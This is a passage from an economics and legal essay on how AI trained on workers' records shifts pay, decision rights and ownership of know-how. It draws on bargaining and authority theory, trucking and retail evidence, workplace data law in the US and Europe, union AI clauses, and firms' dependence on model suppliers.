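| Her practical knowledge becomes scarcer | Rises | Steady or rises | Rises |

To test for lost bargaining power, researchers could compare people in the same occupation and city, some at firms that train models on their workers' records and others at firms that use only a general model. Both groups would get similar offers from other employers, so if pay relative to contribution fell only at the firms that trained on records, weaker demand elsewhere could not easily explain it. Comparing teams within a firm would not work well, because a model trained on one team's chats can also weaken the bargaining position of other teams.

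Researchers would have to follow these workers for several years. Firms rarely cut salaries outright, so a loss of bargaining power would probably appear first as smaller raises and lower offers to new hires. Pay might even rise while the model is being trained, as Gans and Landry predict. Researchers who stopped collecting data at the end of training could then mistake a temporary gain for a permanent one.

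It is also harder to measure what a worker contributes once she uses a model. If a support agent resolves 30 cases a day with the model and a newcomer using it would resolve 24, the firm loses only six cases a day by replacing her. Her output figures alone would not show this, but records from weeks when a substitute covered for her might.

Researchers could also repeat the German study of unexpected deaths. If colleagues still got raises after a death at ordinary firms but not at similar firms that had trained models on their workers' records, the models would probably have made people easier to replace. Such a study would need a very large sample, because the firms in Jäger and colleagues' study had only about a 1.2 percent chance of another death in any later year. Researchers would also have to find out which firms had trained such models, because social security data do not include that.

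## How decision rights move when knowledge can be transferred

Hard-to-replace knowledge can give a worker a say in decisions as well as higher pay. A cafe manager who knows what her neighborhood likes to eat may set her own menu, because the head office would often be wrong if it overruled her. If the head office can learn the same things from her sales records, it has less reason to leave the menu to her.

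In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for letting the person on the spot decide. Replying to economists who thought a planning board could direct a whole economy, he argued that nobody could bring together all the information such a board would need. Much of it concerns passing local circumstances, such as a truck about to travel half empty or spare stock that could cover a shortage. The people who know these things can use that knowledge only if others leave the decision to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask how much of this argument still holds once AI can collect such knowledge and act on it, inside firms as well as across economies.

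### Local knowledge that cannot move

Their theory builds on Hart and Moore's account of ownership. It considers a headquarters and two local managers, who could, for example, each run a cafe in the same chain. A cafe's premises and ovens are worthless without knowledge of the neighborhood. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafes. Each then puts effort into learning that no contract can specify, and afterward they bargain over what they earn together. Each manager can work with headquarters, but the two managers cannot work together without it.

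The bargain follows the Shapley value, so each party gets the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three could join. In three of these orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other two, she joins last.

Suppose a manager's further learning would add 12 to what she and headquarters could earn together from her cafe, but only 2.4 to what she could earn from it on her own. If she owns the cafe, she gets half of the 2.4 and a sixth of the 12, for a total of 3.2. If headquarters owns it, she can earn nothing on her own and gets only the sixth of the 12, or 2. She also gets a third of whatever her learning adds when all three cooperate, whoever owns the cafe.

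Headquarters has equally strong incentives whether or not it owns the cafes. It cannot run a cafe without the manager's knowledge, so if only one manager cooperates, owning the other cafe brings it nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore conclude (Proposition 2) that as long as local knowledge is inalienable, the three produce more in total if the managers own the cafes. Everyone learns too little because they have to share the returns, and ownership gives the managers a reason to learn more. The result holds even if the cafes would gain a great deal from coordination, because coordination requires both managers and is possible under either form of ownership.

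### When headquarters can own the knowledge too

Now suppose the chain trains a model on its cafes' sales, orders and customer messages, and the model captures what the managers know about their neighborhoods. Headquarters can then own that knowledge along with the ovens. Whether it should do so depends on two numbers:

- Local autonomy, written α (alpha), is the share of the value of a manager's learning that she could realize without headquarters. Here it is 2.4 out of 12, or 0.2.
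- The coordination multiplier, written λ (lambda), is the factor by which her learning becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafes together. If joint buying and planning add nothing, λ is 1. If they double the value, it is 2.

A manager who joins headquarters first now adds to a coordinated pair of cafes, so she gets a sixth of 12λ, or 2λ. That is more than the 3.2 she would get as an owner if λ is above 1.6. Proposition 1 gives the general rule, under which centralized ownership produces more in total if:

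λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could realize half the value of their learning alone, the threshold would be 2.5. If they could realize none of it, any gain from coordination would be enough.

Centralizing takes away the manager's fallback, which can reduce her incentive to learn. If λ is 1.3, she gets 2.6 from further learning instead of 3.2, so she will put less effort into it. The chain may then never discover a dish that would have filled her cafe.

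If λ is 2, she gets 4 and has more reason to learn than an owner would. But this assumes headquarters still needs her to use what she learns next. If the model also captures each new discovery from her sales records, headquarters can soon use the discovery without her, and she may gain little from learning even if coordination is very valuable. Cullen and colleagues built their theory around that possibility. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralized control could weaken people's incentives to invest in their skills.

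### How much headquarters can process

Knowledge is of little use to a headquarters that has no time to act on it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the theory to a firm with *N* units, of which headquarters can process only *K*. Only those *K* units gain from coordination. If the managers are all alike, Proposition 3 states that centralized ownership produces more in total if:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

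For a chain of ten cafes, this gives the following thresholds:

| Cafes headquarters can process | Threshold if α = 0.2 | Threshold if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 9.89 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.96 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

AI can raise *K*, because a model can read far more reports than a head office's staff can. With an α of 0.2, doubling capacity from five cafes to ten cuts the threshold from about 2.49 to 1.24. A λ of 1.5, which was well short of the old threshold, would meet the new one. The theory compares only two extremes, in which headquarters owns either all the cafes or none. A real chain that could handle five might take over those five and leave the others to their managers.

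These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for centralized ownership to be more efficient. Headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns the cafes, so centralized ownership may also be more efficient below the threshold.

The conditions are not predictions of what firms will do, because in the theory the parties choose the owners together, so those who gain can compensate those who lose. An employed manager may have no say, and her firm may gain from centralizing even if total output falls. For example, the technician's firm got 50 out of 100 when it had no fallback. With a fallback of 60, it would get 75 even if centralizing reduced joint output to 90.

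### Authority without ownership

Most store and plant managers do not own the assets they work with, yet they make many decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by separating formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing, the boss does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk choosing something worse.

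Suppose headquarters has the formal right to choose a cafe's next project. Headquarters would gain 100 from its own favorite and 75 from the manager's. If headquarters has looked into the options, it picks its own favorite. If only the manager has looked into them, headquarters approves the manager's favorite. If neither has, no project goes ahead.

The manager has less reason to research projects if headquarters is likely to overrule her. Suppose she looks into 80 percent of decisions when headquarters looks into 20 percent, and 60 percent when headquarters looks into 40 percent. The table shows who decides and what the projects are worth to headquarters on average, before the cost of research.

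| Headquarters decides | Manager decides | Nothing happens | Average value to headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 75 |
| 20% | 64% | 16% | 68 |
| 40% | 36% | 24% | 67 |
| 70% | 9% | 21% | 77 |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 91 |

The manager loses almost all her real authority between the top and bottom rows, although headquarters has the same formal authority throughout. A little information leaves headquarters worse off than none, because it discourages the manager more than it helps headquarters. In this example, headquarters must be able to look into more than two-thirds of decisions before it does better than it would by leaving everything to her. A firm whose AI gives it a partial view of its branches might therefore do better to promise not to interfere. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a related result that a boss who wants employees to keep exercising judgment may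 avoid handing decisions to an AI even when the AI is more accurate.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates real authority, including urgent decisions and bosses who supervise too many people to study each proposal. AI that reads every proposal could remove much of what protects that authority without changing job titles or reporting lines. They also show that employees may tell a boss less if she has the right to overrule them and their goals differ sharply from hers. Workers may therefore withhold knowledge to protect their say in decisions, even if their pay is not at risk.

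Ownership and formal authority can also give a firm's owners less power than they expect. Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001), give the example of Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. When investors tried to cut his pay, he left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. Rajan and Zingales argue that power comes from control over any critical resource, including a person's talent. Saatchi's colleagues and clients were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him, so his talent also gave him influence over theirs.

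An organization can create such ties by deciding who gets access to a critical resource. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), an earlier work by Rajan and Zingales, argues that access can give people better incentives than ownership, because access gives them power only if they make the right investment. An employee who learns to get unusually good work out of her firm's model could gain leverage this way without owning any part of it, though the firm can end her access.

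Rajan and Zingales suggest that consulting firms may have grown because they are built around a shared database of past work that the firm can own. A consultant who leaves cannot take the database, but some of her clients may still follow her, as Saatchi's clients did.

### Where AI enters the hierarchy

Many organizations have less knowledgeable people handle routine cases and pass the hard ones to someone who knows more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) add AI to a standard theory of such hierarchies, which calls the first group "workers" and the second "solvers." They find that AI's effects depend on how much it knows and whether it can work on its own.

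If an autonomous AI roughly matches the workers in knowledge, it takes over routine work, and some workers move into solving problems. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their expertise to the output of cheap AI workers. The least knowledgeable lose because they compete with the AI and get help from less capable solvers than before. If the AI instead matches the solvers in knowledge, some solvers move back into routine work. The least knowledgeable people then gain from cheap expert help, and the most knowledgeable still gain from having AI do routine work for them.

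An AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their jobs. But total output is lower than with an autonomous AI. The support tool in *Generative AI at Work* only gave advice, and it also helped the least skilled agents most.

Ide and Talamàs study who solves a problem, but that person may not have the right to act on the solution. A claims handler with an AI adviser may no longer need her supervisor's help but still need his approval. *From Automation to Augmentation* argues more generally that giving every worker expert knowledge flattens a hierarchy only if the firm also gives them the authority to use it, and that the firm may instead send the AI's answers to the supervisor. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds that authority depends on who can judge the AI's output, recognize exceptions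 and take responsibility.

### Evidence from trucks and factories

American trucking provides the best test of whether ownership moves when a central office gets better information. Truckers who own their trucks have a reason to drive them gently. A company driver on a long trip may prefer to speed and take longer breaks, and his employer once had little way of knowing. But owners are harder to direct. A dispatcher cannot force an owner to accept a return load, and if they disagree far from base, the owner can leave with his truck, while a company driver who quits there has to find his own way home.

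On-board computers weakened the case for driver ownership by recording speed, acceleration and fuel use. Hardly any trucks had them in 1987, but about a fifth did by 1992. Over the same period, the share of tractor-trailers owned by their drivers fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), divided the industry into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated trailers based in California. They found that driver ownership fell most in the segments that adopted the most computers, and linked the computers to just over a quarter of the overall decline.

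Consistent with the theory, the link was strongest for long hauls, where drivers have the most scope to speed without being late. It was also stronger for trailers for which return loads are usually available, where a driver's right to refuse costs the company more. However, firms did not install computers at random, and Baker and Hubbard's main estimate uses only the 426 of 3,676 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years.

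The computers recorded how people drove, which made company drivers easier to supervise but did not replace a veteran's knowledge of roads and customers. The study therefore supports the idea that better central information leads to central ownership, but leaves the effect of transferring know-how untested.

The same device could also have opposite effects on who ran the trucks. Some manufacturers and retailers ship goods in their own trucks, while others hire trucking firms. Baker and Hubbard found in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* that features that improved drivers' incentives favored companies' own fleets, while features that helped dispatchers use trucks efficiently favored trucking firms. We therefore can't predict who will end up in control just from knowing that a technology improves information.

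Labro, Lang and Omartian used census data from 2010 and 2015 on more than 25,000 US factories, some of which used predictive analytics, software that forecasts such things as demand and defects. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* reports that plants using more of it gave their managers less say over hiring, pay, pricing, new products and investment. These plants also seemed to need fewer managers. Labro said that for headquarters, the data "acts as a substitute for the private informational advantage of the plant manager".

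Headquarters set more precise targets for managers and tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to those targets. As a result, managers became more accountable for results while controlling fewer of the decisions that produced them.

This study measures managers' discretion directly, which the trucking study does not, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Analytics was most common in professionally managed firms and stable industries, where headquarters might have taken more control anyway. The data also predate generative AI, and forecasting software learns mostly from machine and sales data rather than from managers' judgments.

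### What retail adds

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's most vivid examples come from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out samples, based on forecasts of customer numbers. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said the system had "removed the decision-making process from the store level".

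This case shows that a company can use software to take decisions away from local managers, but not that it first captured what they knew. Some of the know-how may instead have moved from headquarters to the stores as instructions. Store managers could then benefit from the company's expertise without gaining any right to depart from it.

Walmart fits the theory better. Starting in 1987, it linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, so headquarters could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991, its software was generating restocking orders for individual stores, and central managers decided what each store would carry. A store manager's sense of what sold locally had become data that headquarters had the computing power to use. But there was no version of Walmart without the satellite network to compare it with, and the company grew for many other reasons.

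Figures on industry concentration are less direct evidence of the mechanism. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Across the US private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

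Technology that favored central control would be expected to produce these trends, but mergers or weaker competition policy could also produce them. The trends also measure how much of a market a few companies hold, not who makes decisions inside those companies. A chain with 5,000 stores could still let each manager choose what to stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the evidence consistent with their theory and leave future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions.

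*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts that as firms accumulate data and better AI, most employees will lose autonomy, but those who manage the AI will not. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that each manager will supervise more people, until the time needed to review important decisions limits the number. Testing these predictions would require records of comparable work before and after automation, including how often each supervisor makes decisions and how long reviews take. To test the effect of copied expertise, researchers would also need to distinguish models trained on managers' own decisions from those trained only on sales or machine data.

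### When decisions could move outward

Even capable AI may need to act locally, because messages take time to travel. A trading program cannot always wait for instructions from a distant office, and a rover on Mars has to handle many problems itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decision-making to have an advantage in turbulent periods, when fast reactions matter most. But if a machine makes the local decisions, the people who used to make them do not regain their influence. Laws that require a licensed pilot or physician to decide protect human authority more directly.

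AI might also make large firms less necessary. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that many small, specialized AI services could work together through a shared technical standard. Connecting 20 services directly to one another would take 190 connections, but connecting each to a common standard would take only 20. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a similar argument for a headquarters, which also replaces many connections between units with one for each. Whether the saving favors large or small firms therefore depends on whether the hub is an owner who can shut others out or a standard that anyone can use.

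Klein and Wieczorek's prediction holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of services involved. They also acknowledge that control could become centralized again if the standard's owner became a gatekeeper. They have a commercial interest in the idea because they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of market.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show how firms could first shrink and then become very large. They separate AI's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. In their main example, the number of people or AI copies at which a firm gets the most output per member is:

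best size = 1.75/(1 − coordination) − 1

Imas and colleagues give human specialists a coordination score of 0.75, which makes the best firm size 6 members. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and above 1 there is no limit, because a larger firm always produces more per member. Greater competence raises output without changing the best size. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

In the same example, when AI outperforms everyone at tasks but coordinates imperfectly, human coordinators become scarce and earn more than human specialists. If AI also becomes good enough at coordinating, one giant AI firm serves the largest market and some coordinators lose their jobs. Managers may therefore keep their leverage for as long as AI agents coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination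 among agents.

The most direct counterargument comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own theory. If AI can move a cafe manager's knowledge to headquarters, it can also move headquarters' knowledge of purchasing, pricing and accounting to the cafe. The manager could then realize more of the value of her learning without the chain. If her α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for centralizing the two cafes would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make local ownership practical where it was not before, but they still expect centralization where the units depend heavily on one another.

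The manager's bargaining position depends on whether she can keep using that knowledge if talks fail. If she can buy a similar model from an outside developer, she has an alternative to the chain. If she uses headquarters' model through an account that headquarters can close, she may run her cafe better and make more decisions each day, but her α stays at 0.2 because she would lose the model as soon as she tried to use it as leverage.

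## Who controls the work data and the trained model

An employer does not always control a model trained on its workers' knowledge. A cafe chain can close the account a manager uses to access the model, but the chain may only rent the model from an outside developer, which could close the chain's account too.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, investigators collected its emails. The emails became public in 2003, which left neither the company nor its workers in control of them. *AI and Captured Capital* (Ajunwa, 2025) describes how developers then used them to teach systems such as Apple's Siri and Google's Smart Compose how people converse. Ajunwa, a legal scholar, calls such data "captured capital". It is captured because workers have little choice about supplying it, and capital because a company can profit from using or selling it.

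### Who can copy a model and who can switch it off

The agents' employer, the outside developer and OpenAI all contributed to the support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Developers of closed models usually keep fine-tuned versions on their own servers, where customers can use them but cannot download the weights. A firm that pays for fine-tuning may therefore never hold the model that contains its workers' know-how. It can hold the fine-tuned model if it starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

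| How the know-how is captured | Who has the copy | Who can copy or sell it | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers | The firm | The firm, within the model's license | The firm |
| The firm fine-tunes a supplier's closed model | The supplier | Usually neither without the other's agreement | The supplier |
| A contractor's staff produce examples for AI developers | The contractor and its customers | Whoever their contracts allow | Nobody in practice, once a customer has trained on the examples |
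| An employee leaves with a file of weights | The employee and the firm | The employee in practice, but rarely by law | A court, if the firm finds out in time |

Kenyan workers for the outsourcing firm Sama labeled racist, sexist and otherwise harmful text to train ChatGPT to avoid it. Some earned as little as $1.32 an hour, according to a *Time* investigation that Ajunwa cites. Their judgment was used to build the product of a company that did not employ them. Sama also did AI work for Google, Meta and Microsoft, and a contractor that keeps the rights to its examples can sell the same expertise to several clients. Ajunwa adds that employers can sell pooled worker data to data brokers, who may pass it on for purposes the workers never agreed to.

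### What US law gives the employer

An American employee usually has no legal claim to the records of her work. Under the "work made for hire" rule in the 1976 Copyright Act, the employer counts as the author of whatever she writes as part of her job, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Courts also tend to require her to hand over the patent rights to an invention if the firm hired her to solve the problem. Lawsuits over AI companies' use of books and news articles do little for most employees, because those suits concern the rights of copyright owners, and employers normally own what their employees write.

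Ajunwa replies that these rules cover finished products, but work data is an input to production. Copyright does not cover methods, so a support agent's employer cannot use it to stop her from asking customers the same questions in her next job. However, that does not give her a right to the chats. An employer that already has the records can train on them without owning the know-how behind them.

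Once a model has learned the know-how, the firm may be able to protect it as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The management scholar David Teece argues in *AI is Raising the Stakes on Intellectual Capital and IP Rights* that this lets firms turn human capital, which they cannot own, into an asset they own. An employee who takes the weights when she leaves risks a lawsuit, even if the model learned mainly from her.

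A worker can generally still use her own skills elsewhere, but the law is unsettled on which of them count as the firm's secrets. Suppose a loan officer learns to spot weak applications while working at three banks, and a fourth bank then trains a model on her decisions. The fourth bank has a strong claim to the model but a much weaker one to her judgment, some of which her earlier employers paid her to develop. Teece says courts and legislatures still have to decide how to treat such cases. He also warns that if a firm delays capturing expertise, former employees may help competitors capture it. The loan officer could help a fifth bank train a similar model, but both banks could then replace her more easily.

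Privacy law gives most American workers little help. Kim and Leavitt (2026), in *Data Rights for Workers*, trace this to the origins of data protection in privacy law, which was designed mainly for consumers. Of 19 recent state laws, all but California's exclude workers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026), which summarizes their article. Ajunwa explains that workers in California can see the data their employer has collected, ask for corrections or deletions, and opt out of its sale or sharing. But opting out of a sale does not stop the employer from training its own model on the data.

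Kim and Leavitt doubt that extending consumer laws to workers would be enough. Those laws do not cover data from which a company has removed identifying details, and a company can train a model on support chats without the agents' names. Employers also need complete personnel files, so workers cannot always have a right to delete their records. Since a firm uses what it learns from one worker to manage all of them, Kim and Leavitt want collective rights, such as a union representative's right to see the data an employer uses to set wages. This fits Cullen and colleagues' finding that individual ownership of data protects workers poorly when their records duplicate one another.

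Existing labor law might stop employers from using data to obstruct union organizing. But few American workers belong to unions, and The Regulatory Review reports that earlier attempts to enforce the law against such practices failed.

US regulators can make a company delete a trained model. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' photos, after accusing it of misleading those customers. Workers could benefit from a similar remedy only if they had a right that their employer had violated.

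### Data protection and works councils in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers employees as well as consumers. An employer needs a legal basis for processing employees' data, has to tell them the purpose, and cannot freely reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. A company that recorded calls for quality control would therefore need to justify training a model on them. European regulators are skeptical of employees' consent because people who depend on an employer for their income may not feel free to refuse, so employers usually rely on other legal grounds.

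These rules protect personal data, but they do not give workers a share of the income from a model, and they do not apply to truly anonymous records. It is less clear whether they apply to the weights themselves. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that this depends on the model, including how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

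*Data Laws at Work* (2025), by the legal scholar Veena Dubal, criticizes the EU for relying on transparency and consent, arguing that they do too little for people who work under someone else's control. A review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell agrees that even the strictest jurisdictions allow most workplace data collection. Dubal would make some personal data inalienable, so that workers could not give it up even if they wanted to. Like a ban on training, this would protect workers from one another's choices about data but forgo any gain from a better model.

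German workers have a stronger collective right. Staff can elect a works council, and the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore delay a system and bargain over its terms, but may not be able to block it permanently.

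In a German workplace with a works council, a recording program like Meta's would clearly need the council's agreement. In the United States, Meta could start recording and deal with the petition afterward.

However, the German right depends on monitoring by the employer, and know-how can leave a workplace without such monitoring. In January 2024, the Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found that the company was not monitoring anyone because it could not see those accounts. ChatGPT's supplier might still record what employees typed.

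### What unions have negotiated

American actors have won some of the most detailed rights over AI copies of themselves. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, made digital replicas (computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice) an issue in its 2023 strike. Background actors had described being sent to trailers for body scans without being told how studios would use the scans.

Under the 2023 film and television contract, the producer owns a performer's digital replica but generally needs the performer's consent for each use. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that the performer must get a reasonably specific description of the use and sign the consent separately. But a producer can refuse to hire anyone who declines to be scanned, so the right to refuse is most useful to actors who are hard to replace.

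Members approved the 2026 contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, according to Screen Daily. The contract closes several gaps. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the protections now cover replicas made from ordinary film footage as well as scans. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for it unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same terms. Producers need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but they don't have to volunteer it.

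| Agreement | What it covers | What workers get |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2023 | Making and using a performer's replica | Consent, with limited exceptions |
| SAG-AFTRA commercials, 2025 | Training AI on performers' data | Consent |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2026 | Using a replica to dub a performance into another language | Consent, for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027 |
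| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2026 | Using replicas during a strike | A ban wherever the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2026 | Wholly synthetic performers in human roles | Notice, bargaining and possible damages |
| SAG-AFTRA and Writers Guild of America (WGA), 2026 | Licensing past work to train commercial generative AI | Notice and, on request, a discussion |

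The ban on using replicas during a strike preserves performers' leverage when they walk out. The rule on synthetic performers is harder to assess. Producers say they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define the phrase. Producers take a financial risk if they interpret it too broadly, because an arbitrator could award more than a human actor would have earned.

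The unions have much less power over training. SAG-AFTRA's new film and television clause applies only when a producer gets paid for letting an unaffiliated company train a publicly available commercial system, so it does not cover a studio that trains a model for its own use. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* describes a similar right for screenwriters, and The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the change only slightly more onerous for studios. The 2025 commercials contract goes further and, according to SAG-AFTRA, bars advertisers from using performers' data to train AI without consent.

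This pattern makes economic sense because a studio that wants a replica of a particular actor needs that actor's cooperation, but a general video model can learn from thousands of others. The law adds another obstacle, since US employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but can refuse to discuss other subjects. SAG-AFTRA said after the 2023 deal that AI involves both kinds of subject and that the line between them is unclear.

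Little public evidence shows how well these clauses work. Before 2023, some contracts gave producers the right to a performer's "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA considers that language void but said in its FAQ that no arbitrator had ruled on it. The 2026 film and television terms took effect only in July.

Journalists at the news company Politico have enforced a contract clause on the deployment of new technology. The contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice of new technology that would substantially affect their jobs and to bargain over it. It also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by publishing AI-written live summaries of political events and offering subscribers an AI tool that wrote reports. The clause gave the journalists time and a chance to bargain, but not a veto.

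Members of the British actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). The ballot was indicative, which means it shows employers how much support the union has but does not authorize industrial action.

### Should workers own their expertise?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want the law to discourage "expertise theft". They compare current AI training to music sharing on Napster, the service that let people copy songs without paying musicians. They also object to firms training models on their own employees' best work, since few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. They do not consider all AI training theft, but they want legal frameworks that support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output. They expect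 such frameworks would also preserve the incentive to learn. They do not specify exactly what a worker would own.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objects that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. He points out that literate people earned more when few others could read, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. He takes the proposal on expertise theft to mean stronger copyright, and sees no clear link between the proposal and a market failure.

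Stronger copyright would do little for most employees, because their employers would own the copyright. Gans's point about scarcity also applies to the support agents. The newest agents gained most from a model of their best colleagues, and a right to refuse would have let those colleagues deny them that gain. But a market failure is plausible, because workers' motive to withhold knowledge can leave both sides worse off, as in Cullen and colleagues' theory. A right to payment, without a right to refuse, could reduce that motive and still let novices benefit, though someone would have to work out what each agent's chats were worth.

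Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li would have groups bargain over the price. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* starts from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero however much it cost to produce. Journalists, researchers and others could pool their material and appoint a trusted intermediary to negotiate with AI companies. Besides payment, the intermediary could ask for limits on how a company uses the material and for regular reports on that use.

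US antitrust law is an obstacle because independent sellers who agree on a price may be forming an illegal cartel. Vincent and his colleagues want regulators to say which joint ventures are safe, but they acknowledge that collective action by labor could create unhealthy cartels. A pool that charged high prices could also defeat its purpose if only the richest AI companies could afford it. To tell a good offer from a bad one, the intermediaries would need better ways to estimate how much a set of data improves a model.

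Employees cannot pool these records in the first place, because the records belong to their employer. Ajunwa proposes treating the data as workers' stake in the firm, which would give them a say in its use without anyone deciding who owns each record. Workers at each firm would elect a data council to bargain over collection and use. She concedes that council members might know little about AI and might accept quick payments without seeing the long-term effects. Critics of this approach to corporate governance also argue that executives have strong reasons to put shareholders first. A data council would probably need something like a German works council's legal power to withhold agreement.

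Ajunwa also proposes licensing, following a 2024 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and the voice technology company Replica Studios. The agreement set minimum pay for making a voice replica, added payments based on the number of lines used, and let performers keep their voices out of new works. Few other workers have a union that could negotiate such terms.

Ajunwa's most ambitious idea is a guaranteed income for displaced workers, funded by a tax on companies that automate. This avoids having to price anyone's data. It could also help people who still have jobs, because they would have a better fallback if they lost them. Under the technician's equal split, a guaranteed income of 20 would raise her pay by 10. Ajunwa expects support for the idea to be hard to win.

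### When the employer becomes the dependent one

A firm that replaces its staff with a rented model may be in much the same position as the publisher who needed someone else's printing press. Suppose a support center brings in 100 a month and pays its staff 60, so it keeps 40. A rented model could do the same work for 10 a month in running costs, which the supplier would bear. Suppose also that the center and the supplier split the gain from agreeing equally.

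| The center's fallback | What it would keep without the supplier | Price of the model | What it keeps with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its staff are still there | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| The staff have left and it has no other model | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| The staff have left, but it can run an open-weight model | 70 | 20 | 80 |

The model saves 50 a month compared with the staff. While the staff are still there, the center and the supplier get 25 each. Once the staff have left, the supplier can raise its price and take 40. The center is still better off than it was with its staff, but much of what it gained at their expense now goes to the supplier. A long contract at a fixed price would help, but it might not stop the supplier from retiring the version that the center built its procedures around, or from updating it in a way that makes its answers worse.

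*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyzes a similar problem on digital platforms, where a user wants an AI agent to act in her account, for example by booking travel or comparing products. If the platform can block agents at will, it can use that threat to demand better terms from the user and the agent's provider after they have invested in making the agent work there. Both therefore invest too little. But if the user alone decides whether the agent gets access, the provider may neglect security risks that fall on the platform and other people.

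Zhang and Xu propose a compromise in which the platform would have to admit agents certified as meeting standards for security, user authorization and auditing, but could refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate how this could work but do not estimate its effects on any real platform. They study access to accounts, but a contract for a rented model could similarly allow the supplier to suspend a customer for misuse or nonpayment, but not to extract a higher price or weaken a competitor.

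A supplier can quickly withdraw a company's access to a model. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. News outlets had reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned limited computing capacity. Windsurf looked for other companies to host Claude, and it offered a Google model at a discount. It regained direct access in July, after a different company, Cognition, bought it.

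Windsurf was reselling Claude inside its own product and had not laid off workers to use it. It could offer customers other models within days. A firm that had fine-tuned a closed model on years of its own records would find it harder to switch, especially if it had not kept those records in a form it could use to train another model.

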